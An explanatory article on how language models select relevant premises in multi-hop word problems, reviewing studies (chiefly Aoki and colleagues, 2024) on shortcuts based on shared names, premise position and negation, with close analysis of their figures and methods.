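# Surface shortcuts in how language models choose relevant facts: shared words, position and negation

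## How a solver finds the facts it needs

To solve a multi-hop problem, a solver must link several stated facts, each of which supplies what the next one needs. Many school word problems and logic puzzles have this form, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now solve many of them. But before a model can do any arithmetic or logic, it has to separate the facts that lead to the answer from the irrelevant ones. Researchers have found that models sometimes rely on superficial features to do this, favoring facts that name the person in the question, come early in the text, or don't contain the word "not".

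A small problem, which Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, used as an illustration, is enough to show what correct picking involves:

- Peggy has 5 apples.
- Walter has 2 more than Peggy.
- Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy.
- Judy has 2 more than Walter.

The question is how many Judy has, and the answer is 9. Each of the four statements is a premise, a statement given in the problem, whether or not the solver needs it. The premise about Judy's mother is a distractor because it is true in the problem but the answer does not depend on it. Premise selection means choosing which premise to use at the next step.

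A model typically works such a problem out in writing: Peggy has 5, so Walter has 7, so Judy has 9. These intermediate steps are its chain of thought. At first users had to prompt for them with a template. Developers then trained models to produce the steps unprompted, most recently by rewarding final answers that a program can check (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*). The resulting models, called reasoning models, write a long chain of thought before they answer, often at an adjustable level of effort. Opedal and colleagues point out that a reward for the final answer alone carries no information about whether the steps were correct or necessary.

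### Working back from the question

Someone with pencil and paper can find the right premises mechanically:

1. Start from the person the question asks about.
2. Find the premise that fixes that person's number.
3. If it refers to somebody else, repeat step 2 for that person. If it gives a plain number, stop searching.
4. Calculate forwards from the plain number to the person in the question.

To find Judy's number, the solver starts with the premise "Judy has 2 more than Walter", so it needs Walter's number. Walter's number depends on Peggy's, and Peggy has 5, so the search ends there. The solver then works back along the same path to get 7 for Walter and 9 for Judy. It doesn't need any facts about Judy's mother, because nobody on the path depends on her.

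Computer scientists call this backward chaining. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for logic puzzles, where the solver has to prove or disprove a statement. The solver first checks whether a given fact settles the statement. If none does, it looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the statement and makes that rule's conditions its new goals. It treats each new goal the same way until the facts settle them or no rule applies.

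Forward chaining works in the opposite direction, starting from the given facts. It draws whatever conclusions they allow and adds these to the known facts until it reaches the goal. From Peggy's 5 apples, a forward solver can work out Walter's 7 or the mother's 2, and only the question shows that Walter's number is the one needed. With four premises, the solver wastes just one subtraction. Kazemi and colleagues argue that in larger problems a forward solver must search through a vast number of combinations of facts and rules, and that it is also hard to determine when it should give up.

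Two definitions from Aoki and colleagues make it possible to measure how well a solver selects. The minimal solution is the sequence of premises that reaches the answer with no unneeded step. The distance to the answer, *d*, is the smallest number of steps still needed to reach it. In the apples problem *d* starts at 3 and the minimal solution brings it down by one each time:

| Premise used | What the solver now knows | *d* |
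|---|---|---|
| none yet | nothing | 3 |
| Peggy has 5 apples | Peggy has 5 | 2 |
| Walter has 2 more than Peggy | Walter has 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 |
| Judy has 2 more than Walter | Judy has 7 + 2 = 9 | 0 |

When the solver takes a detour, *d* does not change on that step. If the solver works out the mother's apples straight after Peggy's, *d* goes 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, and the answer is still 9. Taking a needed premise too early has the same effect. A solver that starts with "Walter has 2 more than Peggy" cannot yet work out how many apples Walter has, so *d* stays at 3 and the solver has to come back to that premise later.

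The written solution doesn't show most of this work. The search starts with Judy and reaches Peggy last, but the chain of thought starts with Peggy. A model that reliably writes the minimal solution must therefore have traced the dependencies all the way back before it writes the first line.

Models can learn to do this. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on artificial school problems whose sample solutions contained only the necessary quantities. On new problems it almost always wrote the shortest solution, without first writing out the backward search. In their terms, the model distinguished the quantities it *could* compute next (after Peggy, both Walter and the mother) from those it also *needed* (only Walter). But it had trained only on problems of this type, in large numbers, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that the finding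 carries over directly to large general models such as GPT-4.

### Three shortcuts on the same problem

A surface shortcut is a rule for picking premises by their wording or placement rather than by what follows from them. Research papers usually call this a "heuristic", a word that also covers sound rules of thumb. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) defines word-based shortcuts as relying on the identity of the words rather than their meaning.

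Suppose a solver takes every premise that names Judy. This is selection by lexical overlap, which means choosing premises that share words, especially names, with the question. The solver finds "Judy has 2 more than Walter", which it needs, but also picks up the distractor about Judy's mother and misses the premises about Peggy and Walter. A stricter version that can tell Judy from her mother would avoid the distractor but still find only one of the three premises it needs. The question names the person at the end of the chain, so matching that name finds only the last link, while the earlier links are about other people. Aoki and colleagues left the final step out of one of their analyses because a model can get it right by name matching alone.

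Matching each new name as it comes up nearly repairs the rule. Judy leads to Walter, and Walter leads to Peggy, but three premises mention Peggy and only one determines her number. The other two use her as a point of comparison. Backward chaining depends on this difference in role, which word matching doesn't detect.

The rule of taking the first premise works in the apples problem as written, because the minimal solution begins with "Peggy has 5 apples". If the sentence about Judy's mother is moved to the top, the same rule selects this distractor, even though the facts and the answer haven't changed. A solver that extends the rule and works through all the premises in their original order computes 5, 7, 2 and 9, which gives the correct answer but includes an unnecessary third calculation.

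The rule "skip premises with 'not'" differs a little because it only excludes premises. In the original problem, it has nothing to exclude. If we add the sentence "Walter does not have 4 pencils", the rule correctly skips it. But if we reword the premise about Walter as "Walter does not have the same number as Peggy but 2 more", the rule skips that too, even though the meaning is unchanged. This removes the only connection between Judy and Peggy, so the solver has no number to start from.

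### Why the shortcuts often work

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Relying on shared words, position or negation fits that definition, because in much ordinary text each of these cues goes together with relevance without determining it.

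The sentence that shares the most words with a question often contains the answer, but how often varies widely between datasets. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) measured this in several collections of questions about passages of text. The best-matching sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of questions in SQuAD, a widely used collection built on Wikipedia passages, and for 4.2% in QAngaroo, where the solver must chain facts together. Text and question length account for part of the gap. QAngaroo's texts average 57 sentences, compared with five in SQuAD, and its questions are fragments of about four words, which leaves little to match. But length is unlikely to explain all of it, because the best-matching sentence still contained the answer for 46.3% of questions in NewsQA, whose news articles average 30 sentences.

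Training data can reward word matching just as strongly. MNLI is a dataset used to train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), an early demonstration of the problem, found 2,158 examples in MNLI that support a word-matching rule and 261 that contradict it.

Systems have also used position as a shortcut. The opening of a news article often, but not always, summarises its main points. Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, found that the summarising systems of the time relied on this far too much and did badly on articles that put important material later.

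Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) examined eight collections of language tasks in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*. In seven of them, between 0.8% and 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in general English. They then checked examples by hand to see whether removing the negation would change the correct answer. It would have made no difference in 97.7% of cases in QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a text answers a question, and in 45.1% of cases in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice collection. They also tested the language model RoBERTa on QNLI, where it scored 0.92 out of 1 when the negation was unimportant and 0.67 when it mattered. This is only indirect support for the idea that models learn to skip whole premises, since ignoring the word "not" is a different mistake from ignoring the sentence around it.

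None of this proves where any particular chatbot's habits come from. Aoki and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, and they leave the origin of the biases they measured to future research.

### Extra premises, missing premises and wrong answers

A solver can use a premise it does not need, miss one it does need, or give a wrong answer. Experiments measure all three, and it is easy to take one for another. The apples problem shows how they come apart:

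| Written solution | Unneeded premise used? | Needed premise missed? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peggy 5, Walter 7, Judy 9 | no | no | right |
| Peggy 5, mother 2, Walter 7, Judy 9 | yes | no | right |
| Peggy 5, Judy 5 + 2 = 7 | no | yes | wrong |
| Peggy 5, mother 2, Judy 2 + 2 = 4 | yes | yes | wrong |
| Peggy 5, Walter 7, Judy 10 | no | no | wrong |

Much of the early work counted wrong answers. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) reports that a single irrelevant sentence significantly lowered performance on school mathematics problems, which is good evidence that distractors do harm. But a count of wrong answers doesn't distinguish the missing premise about Walter from the addition error that gives Judy 10 apples, and it doesn't include the needless calculation of the mother's apples when the solver still reaches the right answer.

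The needless calculation is logically valid, since Judy's mother does have 2 apples. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) distinguishes invalid steps from steps like this one, which are valid but misleading. When proofs by the best models in that study went wrong, the first departure from the correct path was far more often a misleading step than an invalid one. Recovery was common, though, and many correct proofs also contained misleading steps. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, sometimes left the correct path and then returned to it.

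Later studies score the solution path as well as the final answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, count a path as correct only if it contains every required quantity and no extraneous ones. They found that distraction affected the accuracy of final answers less than the accuracy of paths. Their path score doesn't distinguish between solutions that include an extraneous quantity and solutions that omit a required one.

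*Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. It defines efficiency as the number of statements in the shortest proof divided by the number in the model's proof, counting both given and derived statements. The shortest proof for Judy has three premises and two derived statements (Walter's 7 and Judy's 9), five in all. The detour through her mother adds one premise and one derived statement, so efficiency falls to 5/7, or about 71%. Because a model may repeat a premise only to dismiss it, the paper also calculates efficiency from derived statements alone, which here gives 2/3. A separate measure records what share of the shortest proof the model found.

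The separation is useful for interpreting the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Its efficiency fell from 60.2% when the distractors shared neither person nor object with the question to 34.0% when they shared both, as "Judy's mother" and "apples" do. The share of needed statements it found barely changed, from 84.5% to 85.4%. Overlap with the question therefore led the model to do extra work but not to miss more of the necessary steps. These figures cover only problems that the model answered correctly, so counting wrong answers would not have revealed this effect. Measuring missed premises from text also has a limit, because a model can take account of a step without writing it down. Roughly 15% of the needed statements were absent from these solutions, even though all of them reached the right answer.

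The final answer is even less informative for stronger models. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered 99.4% of the problems correctly without distractors and 97.6% with three connected groups of them, which leaves almost no room to see a difference. High efficiency does not guarantee correctness either. In 2026, Opedal and colleagues tested the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on logic problems and gave credit only for entirely correct proofs. Its efficiency was 94.3%, but its accuracy was 79.6%.

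## One added sentence: names, position and negation

Researchers can test whether models follow surface cues by adding a single distractor to a problem, varying its wording or place, and counting how often the model uses it. Aoki and colleagues did this in a November 2024 paper for EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. They tested Google's PaLM 2, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which all predate the first reasoning models.

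Each prompt began with four worked examples whose solutions contained only the needed steps. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. They give no estimate of how much the results would change with a different sample of problems.

### Building and detecting the distractors

The first set of problems came from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems. Aoki and colleagues kept problems that featured exactly one person from a list of 50 names, because a new fact about somebody else would then leave the answer unchanged. They also replaced every pronoun with the person's name. This gave them 76 problems. In one of them James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each 60 meters long, and the question is how many meters he runs in a week (540). Each problem then received one of four distractors:

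| Distractor | How the researchers made it | Possible sentence for James |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Copy a sentence from the problem, change the name and the numbers, and insert it anywhere except at the start | Bob decides to run 2 sprints 2 times a week. |
| Same name | Use the same sentence in the same place, but make it about the person's mother, father, son or "neighborhood" | James's mother decides to run 2 sprints 2 times a week. |
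| Earlier | Move the neutral sentence closer to the start | Bob decides to run 2 sprints 2 times a week. |
| Negated | Fill in a fixed template about apples, bananas, grapes, pencils or books | James doesn't have 4 pencils. |

The second set contains artificial problems like the apples problem, but with a chain of four people instead of three. One sentence gives the first person a number, the next three each compare a person with the one before, and the question asks about the last person. The neutral distractor compares a fifth person with one of the four, as in "Eve has 12 fewer grapes than Bob". The same-name version makes this fifth person a relative of the person in the question. The negated version changes only "has" to "doesn't have".

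The researchers searched the chain of thought for the distractor's numbers in GSM8K problems and for its subject, such as "Eve", in the artificial problems. They counted a single appearance as use of the distractor. Neither search distinguishes a model that calculates with the distractor from one that mentions it only to dismiss it.

### Names

The printed results for GSM8K are percentages, but with 76 problems it is easier to judge them as counts:

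| GSM8K problems in which the distractor appeared | Neutral | Same name | Earlier | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 14 (18.4%) | 44 (57.9%) | 15 (19.7%) | 13 (17.1%) |
| Llama 2 | about 33 (43.2%) | 53 (69.7%) | 38 (50.0%) | 11 (14.5%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 27 (35.5%) | 51 (67.1%) | 28 (36.8%) | 17 (22.4%) |
| GPT-4 | 16 (21.1%) | 27 (35.5%) | 17 (22.4%) | 16 (21.1%) |

Llama 2's 43.2% is slightly off, since 33 out of 76 would be 43.4%. The reported figure matches 32 out of 74, so it may come from a run with two fewer problems.

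All four models used the distractor more often when it contained the name from the question. The increase was 30 problems for PaLM 2, 24 for GPT-3.5, about 20 for Llama 2 and 11 for GPT-4. GPT-4's increase would be borderline evidence by the usual statistical standards if the two conditions were independent samples. A paired test would be more informative because both conditions use the same underlying problems, but it requires results for each problem, and the paper gives only totals.

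The comparison is fairly clean because the two distractors have the same sentence pattern and position. The prompt also worked against the effect, since one of its four examples asks about Julie's reading and includes the sentence "Julie's mother makes $18.00 an hour", which the sample solution ignores. The models still used same-name distractors.

It is less certain that the repeated word is the cause. James's mother is connected to James in a way that Bob isn't, so a reader might reasonably expect her to matter to the story. A version with "his mother" would have kept the family connection and removed the repeated name, but the researchers didn't include one.

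The artificial problems give a less uniform picture:

| Artificial problems in which the distractor appeared | Neutral | Same name | Earlier | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 10.3% | 42.3% | 12.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 2 | 32.6% | 67.7% | 33.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.0% | 15.0% | 49.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

There were probably 300 of these problems. Aoki and colleagues give that size for the datasets in their second experiment, which tested at which step of a solution the shortcuts appear, and most of the percentages here fit it. GPT-4's 0.01% does not, because one problem out of 300 is 0.33%. The figure could be the proportion 0.01, which is three problems, with a percent sign added by mistake. Either way, GPT-4 used almost none of the distractors.

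PaLM 2 and Llama 2 again used the same-name distractor far more than the neutral one. GPT-3.5 used the same-name distractor less often, in 15.0% of problems compared with 21.0% for the neutral one, a difference of about 18 problems. That decrease is small enough to be chance, but it contrasts with the large increase GPT-3.5 showed on GSM8K. A model's sensitivity to names therefore seems to depend on the kind of problem, and a single figure for GPT-3.5's name bias would be misleading.

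*言語モデルの思考連鎖的推論における探索戦略の動的変化*, a shorter Japanese paper by Aoki, Kudo and colleagues from March 2024, had already tested the name effect in GPT-3.5 on GSM8K problems. The model used a distractor about a relative of the person in the question 59.5% of the time, compared with 39.2% for one about an unrelated person. These percentages fit 44 and 29 problems out of 74. The gap is in the same direction as in the later paper but somewhat smaller.

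The other, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, is much larger. It generated 58,052 variations of 100 school problems, each with one irrelevant sentence, and evaluated a sample of 4,000. Some of these sentences reused a name from the problem, as in "Jeanne's father", and others used a new name, such as "Ada". With chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 68.3% of problems when the name overlapped and 76.6% when it didn't. Text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, solved 68.7% and 68.1%, so the overlap made little difference to its average. These scores cover only final answers, which can hide extra uses of the irrelevant sentence.

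### Position

On GSM8K, moving the distractor forward changed the result by one problem each for PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama 2 used the earlier distractor in about five more problems. A difference of one problem in 76 is too small to be evidence of a position bias, but the paper counts all four results as evidence because every difference has the predicted sign.

On the artificial problems, only GPT-3.5 used the distractor much more often. Its rate rose from 21.0% to 49.0%, or roughly 84 more problems out of 300. PaLM 2 used it on about five more problems and Llama 2 on one more, while GPT-4 never used it.

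The results may be weak partly because the test was weak. According to the paper's main text, the distractor stands at the beginning of the problem, but according to the appendix, it stands at a random place closer to the beginning than before. If the appendix is right, many distractors moved by only a sentence or two, and a model that always picks the first premise would often have treated both versions alike. In their Japanese paper, Aoki and colleagues compared distractors at the very start and very end of GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 used the distractor in 39.2% of cases when it came first and 27.0% when it came last, which fits 29 and 20 problems out of 74. This gap is larger than the one-problem gap in the later study, but it again concerns GPT-3.5. The evidence for a position effect in this experiment therefore comes almost entirely from one model.

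### Negation

On GSM8K, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seem to avoid sentences with "not". Llama 2 used the negated distractor in about 22 fewer problems than the neutral one, and GPT-3.5 in 10 fewer. PaLM 2 used it in one fewer, and GPT-4 showed no difference.

The negated distractor differs from the neutral one in more than the word "not". The neutral distractor for James is about Bob and sprints, while the negated one is about James and pencils. The template takes its name from the problem, and the selection rule allowed only one listed name per problem, so the negated distractor normally names the person the question asks about. Judging by the results for names, this should make models use it more. The change of topic probably has the opposite effect, because a sentence about pencils is easy to ignore in a problem about running, with or without "not". In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted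 by Irrelevant Context*, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of problems when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic, a larger gap than the one for names.

Unlike the later paper, the Japanese paper compares plain and negated versions of the added sentence. The researchers added a sentence such as "Xavier has 4 apples", or its negation, to each GSM8K problem. GPT-3.5 used the plain sentence in 27.0% of problems and the negated one in 24.3%, a difference of two problems out of 74. Most of GPT-3.5's ten-problem drop in the later study was therefore probably due to the subject of the sentence rather than the negation.

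The artificial problems also isolate the effect of negation, which is large but inconsistent across models. Negating the distractor reduced how often GPT-3.5 used it from 21.0% to zero, and PaLM 2 from 10.3% to 4.3%, but Llama 2 used the negated distractor more often (41.7% compared with 32.6%). GPT-4's rate was already too low to show a decrease.

For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the worked examples are a simple alternative explanation. Two of the four examples in the prompt for the artificial problems contain a negated premise (one is "Xavier doesn't have 3 more apples than Ivan"), and neither solution uses it. A model could learn from these examples to skip sentences with *doesn't*. That rule would also work well here, since the sentence about Xavier doesn't determine how many apples he has. Whether skipping such a premise is an error at all is a separate question.

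### Using a distractor and still getting the answer right

Aoki and colleagues also recorded how many final answers were correct, mainly to check that the models were producing sensible output:

| Correct answers | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, neutral | 49 (64.5%) | 23 (30.3%) | 62 (81.6%) | 65 (85.5%) |
| GSM8K, same name | 45 (59.2%) | 26 (34.2%) | 49 (64.5%) | 64 (84.2%) |
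| GSM8K, earlier | 46 (60.5%) | 23 (30.3%) | 62 (81.6%) | 63 (82.9%) |
| GSM8K, negated | 54 (71.1%) | 21 (27.6%) | 63 (82.9%) | 70 (92.1%) |
| Artificial, neutral | 60.0% | 21.3% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| Artificial, same name | 58.7% | 14.3% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| Artificial, earlier | 77.0% | 22.3% | 87.6% | 98.0% |
| Artificial, negated | 80.7% | 20.0% | 82.9% | 99.7% |

On GSM8K, the shared name led PaLM 2 to use the distractor in 30 more problems, but it gave only four fewer correct answers. GPT-4 used the distractor in 11 more problems and gave one fewer correct answer, while Llama 2 gave three more. Only GPT-3.5 did substantially worse, with 13 fewer correct answers and 24 more uses of the distractor. Even then, at least 24 of the 51 GPT-3.5 solutions that contained the same-name distractor must have ended in the right answer, because the model got only 27 problems wrong in total.

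In the artificial problems, accuracy also held up when the model used the distractor more. GPT-3.5 used the earlier-placed distractor more than twice as often as the neutral one, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 84.6% to 87.6%. Using the distractor is harmless in these problems because no needed premise refers to the fifth person.

Some GSM8K solutions that appear to use the distractor probably don't. With the negated distractor, the search flagged 16 of GPT-4's solutions, but GPT-4 answered 70 of the 76 problems correctly, so at least 10 of the flagged solutions were right. GPT-4 is unlikely to have included the pencils James doesn't have in its calculation of a running distance and still reached the correct answer of 540 meters. More likely, the number in the distractor also appeared in the solution for some other reason.

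The way the researchers chose the numbers makes such coincidences likely. They took a number from the problem, multiplied it by 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and rounded down. Halves and doubles are common intermediate results in school problems. The rule can also return the original number. For example, 3 times 1.2 is 3.6, which rounds down to 3, and the same happens with 1, 2 and 4. If the distractor about Bob contains a 3, any correct solution for James will contain it too.

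These coincidences should affect the neutral, same-name and earlier distractors about equally, so they can't explain PaLM 2's increase from 14 problems to 44. But they probably make all the GSM8K percentages too high. GPT-4's rate for neutral distractors was 21.1% on GSM8K, where the search used numbers, and zero on the artificial problems, where it used names. The two kinds of problem also differ in other ways, but some of that 21.1% may come from such coincidences.

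Searching for the subject can also miss errors. GPT-4's accuracy on the artificial problems fell from 98.7% to 94.0% with the same-name distractor, about 14 more wrong answers, although the search found almost no use of the distractor. If GPT-4 sometimes mistook the sentence about Judy's mother for one about Judy, it would have written "Judy has ...", and a search for "Judy's mother" would have missed the error. The paper doesn't include the solutions needed to check this.

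PaLM 2's accuracy on the artificial problems rose from 60.0% to 77.0% when the distractor moved forward, while its use of the distractor barely changed. Moving one irrelevant sentence shouldn't make the problems that much easier. Perhaps the two sets of problems also differed in some other way, such as the order of the remaining sentences. If so, small differences between the columns mean even less.

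### Changing the worked examples

If models copy habits from the examples in the prompt, then stronger hints in the examples should produce stronger habits. Aoki and colleagues tested this on the artificial problems by rewriting the examples in three ways. To encourage name matching, they filled the path to the answer with relatives of the person in the question. To encourage a preference for early premises, they put the needed premises first and in the right order. To encourage avoidance of negation, they added more negated premises that the solution ignores. They then tested each set of examples with the matching distractor:

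| Use of the distractor with original → rewritten examples | Same name | Earlier | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 42.3% → 41.0% | 12.0% → 14.0% | 4.3% → 5.7% |
| Llama 2 | 67.7% → 82.0% | 33.0% → 93.3% | 41.7% → 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.0% → 11.7% | 49.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.01% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Llama 2 followed the hints in all three cases, and its use of early distractors nearly tripled. The other three models changed much less. GPT-3.5's largest change, from 49.0% to 35.0%, went against the hint. Aoki and colleagues conclude that, at least in the models other than Llama 2, the shortcuts do not come simply from imitating the examples.

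This reading is reasonable for names and position, and the original examples support it. Three of the four start with a premise that the solution doesn't need, so GPT-3.5 can't have learned from them to favor early sentences. The examples don't clearly favor name matching either, because a question about Yvonne requires a premise about her son, while a question about Kevin includes an unneeded premise about his friend.

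The control is not very informative about negation, because the original examples already showed solvers ignoring every negated premise, and the rewritten ones only added more such cases. GPT-3.5 was also at zero before the change, so it could not go lower. To find out whether the examples had taught it to skip negated premises, the researchers would have had to remove those premises from the examples or include some that a solver needs.

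The control also lacks a neutral distractor, so we can't tell whether the rewritten examples made Llama 2 more sensitive to early sentences in particular or more likely to use any distractor. The rise to 93.3% is so large that position is a likely cause, but the smaller rise for names, from 67.7% to 82.0%, could come from greater sensitivity to names or a greater tendency to use any distractor. One of the rewritten name examples also has a mistake in its solution, which calculates that Dave has 20 apples but gives 10 as the final answer.

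### Newer models

No one appears to have directly replicated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is the 2025 efficiency study by Opedal and colleagues. Two of its conditions resemble the neutral and same-name distractors in the artificial problems. In one, the irrelevant premises share only an object, such as telescopes, with the question. In the other, they also concern people such as "Bernhard's son" when the question is about Bernhard.

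Adding the shared name lowered efficiency from 43.5% to 34.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 32.4% to 31.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. When the researchers counted only the statements that a model derived itself, Llama's efficiency still fell, from 50.3% to 44.2%, but Qwen's rose from 40.1% to 46.2%. The effect of names thus reappeared clearly in only one of the two newer models. These problems contained three groups of connected distractors instead of a single sentence, so the size of the changes isn't comparable with the percentages from 2024.

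The same study tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on problems with a single irrelevant premise. It answered 98.2% of them correctly, compared with 98.4% of equally long problems with no irrelevant content, so the added sentence did not measurably reduce its accuracy. The study doesn't give this kind of efficiency score for DeepSeek-R1, so it's unclear whether the model spent any steps on the irrelevant sentence.

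Distractors can still make smaller reasoning models much less accurate. In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added an average of 2.7 irrelevant facts per problem to school problems in Bangla. The accuracy of two Qwen 3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, fell by 14 to 20 percentage points. Across the models they tested, the most harmful distractors gave quantities of the same kind of object for related people, places or situations. Error rates with these distractors ranged from 46% to 94%, compared with 24% to 81% for distractors that described another property of an object already in the problem.

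That ranking fits the idea that facts about James's mother are harder to ignore than unrelated ones. But Al Nazi and colleagues counted wrong answers, not how often models used the distractor, and they did not compare the same sentence with and without the name from the question. Their result fits equally well with models being misled by a related person whose name they have never seen before.

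## Choosing the next step far from the answer and close to it

In their second experiment, Aoki and colleagues asked when in a solution a model is most likely to pick the wrong premise. They expected surface cues to matter most at the beginning. The most steps remain at that point, so a model that can track only a few would have to choose its first premises on some other basis.

### Testing one choice at a time

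The researchers used artificial problems with a chain of five people, so the distance to the answer, *d*, starts at 5. With simple numbers, such a problem could contain these needed premises:

- Peggy has 5 apples.
- Walter has 2 more than Peggy.
- Alice has 4 more than Walter.
- Bob has 3 fewer than Alice.
- Judy has 1 more than Bob.

The question is how many apples Judy has, and the answer is 9. The researchers gave the model the correct steps up to a certain point, a technique known as teacher forcing, and recorded which premise it used next. This way, a mistake at one step couldn't affect the model's choices at later steps.

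At each step they measured, two premises continue from the person whose number the model already has. One leads to Judy and the other is a distractor:

| Last step supplied | *d* | Needed premise | Paired distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | Peggy has 5 apples | not measured |
| Peggy has 5 | 4 | Walter has 2 more than Peggy | Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy |
| Walter has 7 | 3 | Alice has 4 more than Walter | Judy's father has 1 more than Walter |
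| Alice has 11 | 2 | Bob has 3 fewer than Alice | Judy's son has 6 more than Alice |
| Bob has 8 | 1 | Judy has 1 more than Bob | not measured |

The distractors in the table test name matching, because they concern relatives of the person in the question. To test position, the researchers used distractors about unrelated people and put them before the needed premises. Each set had 300 problems. Every problem also contained further distractors to even out how often each name appeared.

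The score *r* is the number of times the model chose the paired distractor, divided by the number of times it chose either that distractor or the needed premise. Suppose the researchers supply Peggy's number in all 300 problems, and the model continues with Judy's mother in 180, with Walter in 90 and with something else in 30. Then *r* is 180 / (180 + 90), or 0.67, and the other 30 problems don't count. A model that always follows the path scores 0, and one that picks randomly between the two premises scores 0.5. A score above 0.5 therefore means that something about the distractor makes the model more likely to choose it.

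Aoki and colleagues left out the last step, which name matching alone can solve, and the first step. The first is the only one that uses a plain number, and there is no earlier person for a distractor to refer back to. They therefore measured three choices, with four, three and two steps to go. They also left out negation because it is a cue for avoiding premises. A model that skips a negated distractor may be following the cue, or it may have correctly worked out that the premise leads nowhere.

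### More wrong choices early on

The models chose the distractor more often when more steps remained, and *r* was typically above 0.5. The trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. The paper shows these results only in a graph, without exact values or margins of error, so the size and reliability of the differences are hard to judge.

GPT-4's result is surprising because the model used almost none of the distractors in the first experiment's artificial problems. The new problems were harder because they had a longer chain and many more distractors, and at each measured step one distractor followed naturally from the step before.

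*r* can fall near the answer even if the cue affects the model's guesses just as much, because the model may be able to identify the right path more often there. If the model can identify the path with probability *k*, and otherwise takes the distractor with probability *c*, then *r* = (1 − *k*) × *c*. With *c* fixed at 0.8, *r* is 0.8 for a model that can never identify the path and 0.4 for one that can do so half the time. To measure *c* separately, the researchers would have needed the same problems with paired distractors that carry no cue.

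A follow-up with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to this. It included eight plain distractors for each one that carried a cue, and the researchers counted 100 choices at each step. Both models chose the needed premise more often as they got closer to the answer. When they chose a distractor, it carried the cue more often than the one time in nine expected by chance, which Aoki and colleagues take as evidence that the models were following the cue.

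But one in nine is the right benchmark only if all the distractors are equally natural next steps. In the template for the main experiment, seven of the eight plain distractors compare people with somebody who isn't on the path to the answer, such as a friend of Judy's mother. A model that has only worked out Peggy's number can't calculate anything from such a sentence. If the follow-up used similar sentences, the model would have chosen the distractor containing the cue more than one time in nine even if the cue had been removed.

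GPT-3.5 was an exception when the distractors shared the name in the question, because it didn't choose them less often as it approached the answer. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the larger number of distractors may have reduced its attention to the distractors. GPT-3.5 was also the exception for names on the artificial problems in the first experiment.

### Looking ahead or matching words

Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can trace only a limited number of steps between their current position and the answer. On this view, models rely on surface cues while the answer is too many steps away and switch to goal-directed reasoning once it is close enough.

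A simpler explanation doesn't involve a switch. Suppose the model has just worked out Alice's number and has to choose between Bob and Judy's son. The question is about Judy, and the premise that gives Judy's number also names Bob. A model that looks for names next to "Judy" will find Bob without planning anything. With three steps to go, it has to match names across two premises, and with four, across three.

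Suppose the model succeeds at each of these matches 70% of the time. It then finds the right path in 70% of cases with two steps to go, 49% with three and 34% with four. If it takes the distractor in 80% of the remaining cases, *r* is 0.24, 0.41 and 0.53 respectively. *r* therefore rises with distance even though the model uses the same method at every step.

The template makes the choice closest to the answer easier in another way. Two people are compared with Bob but nobody is compared with Judy's son, so a model could reject the son because no other premise mentions him.

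Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, avoided both problems in a test of planning without written reasoning. They gave models a network in which several branches spread from a central point. The model had to name the first point on the branch that leads to a given target. All the branches had the same length and structure, so the model couldn't rule any of them out as a dead end.

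They excluded two-step branches because a model can solve these by naming the point directly connected to the target. The choice between Bob and Judy's son has this form, since Bob is directly connected to Judy. So by this standard, the choice closest to the answer among the three that Aoki and colleagues measured requires no look-ahead. Only the difference between three and four remaining steps is relevant to how far the models can look ahead.

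Even so, Xu and colleagues' results support the idea that look-ahead is limited. Without examples, GPT-4o performed above chance on branches of up to four steps. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off, did so on branches of up to five steps without examples and seven with them. These limits are generous, because even a small advantage over guessing counted if it was statistically clear.

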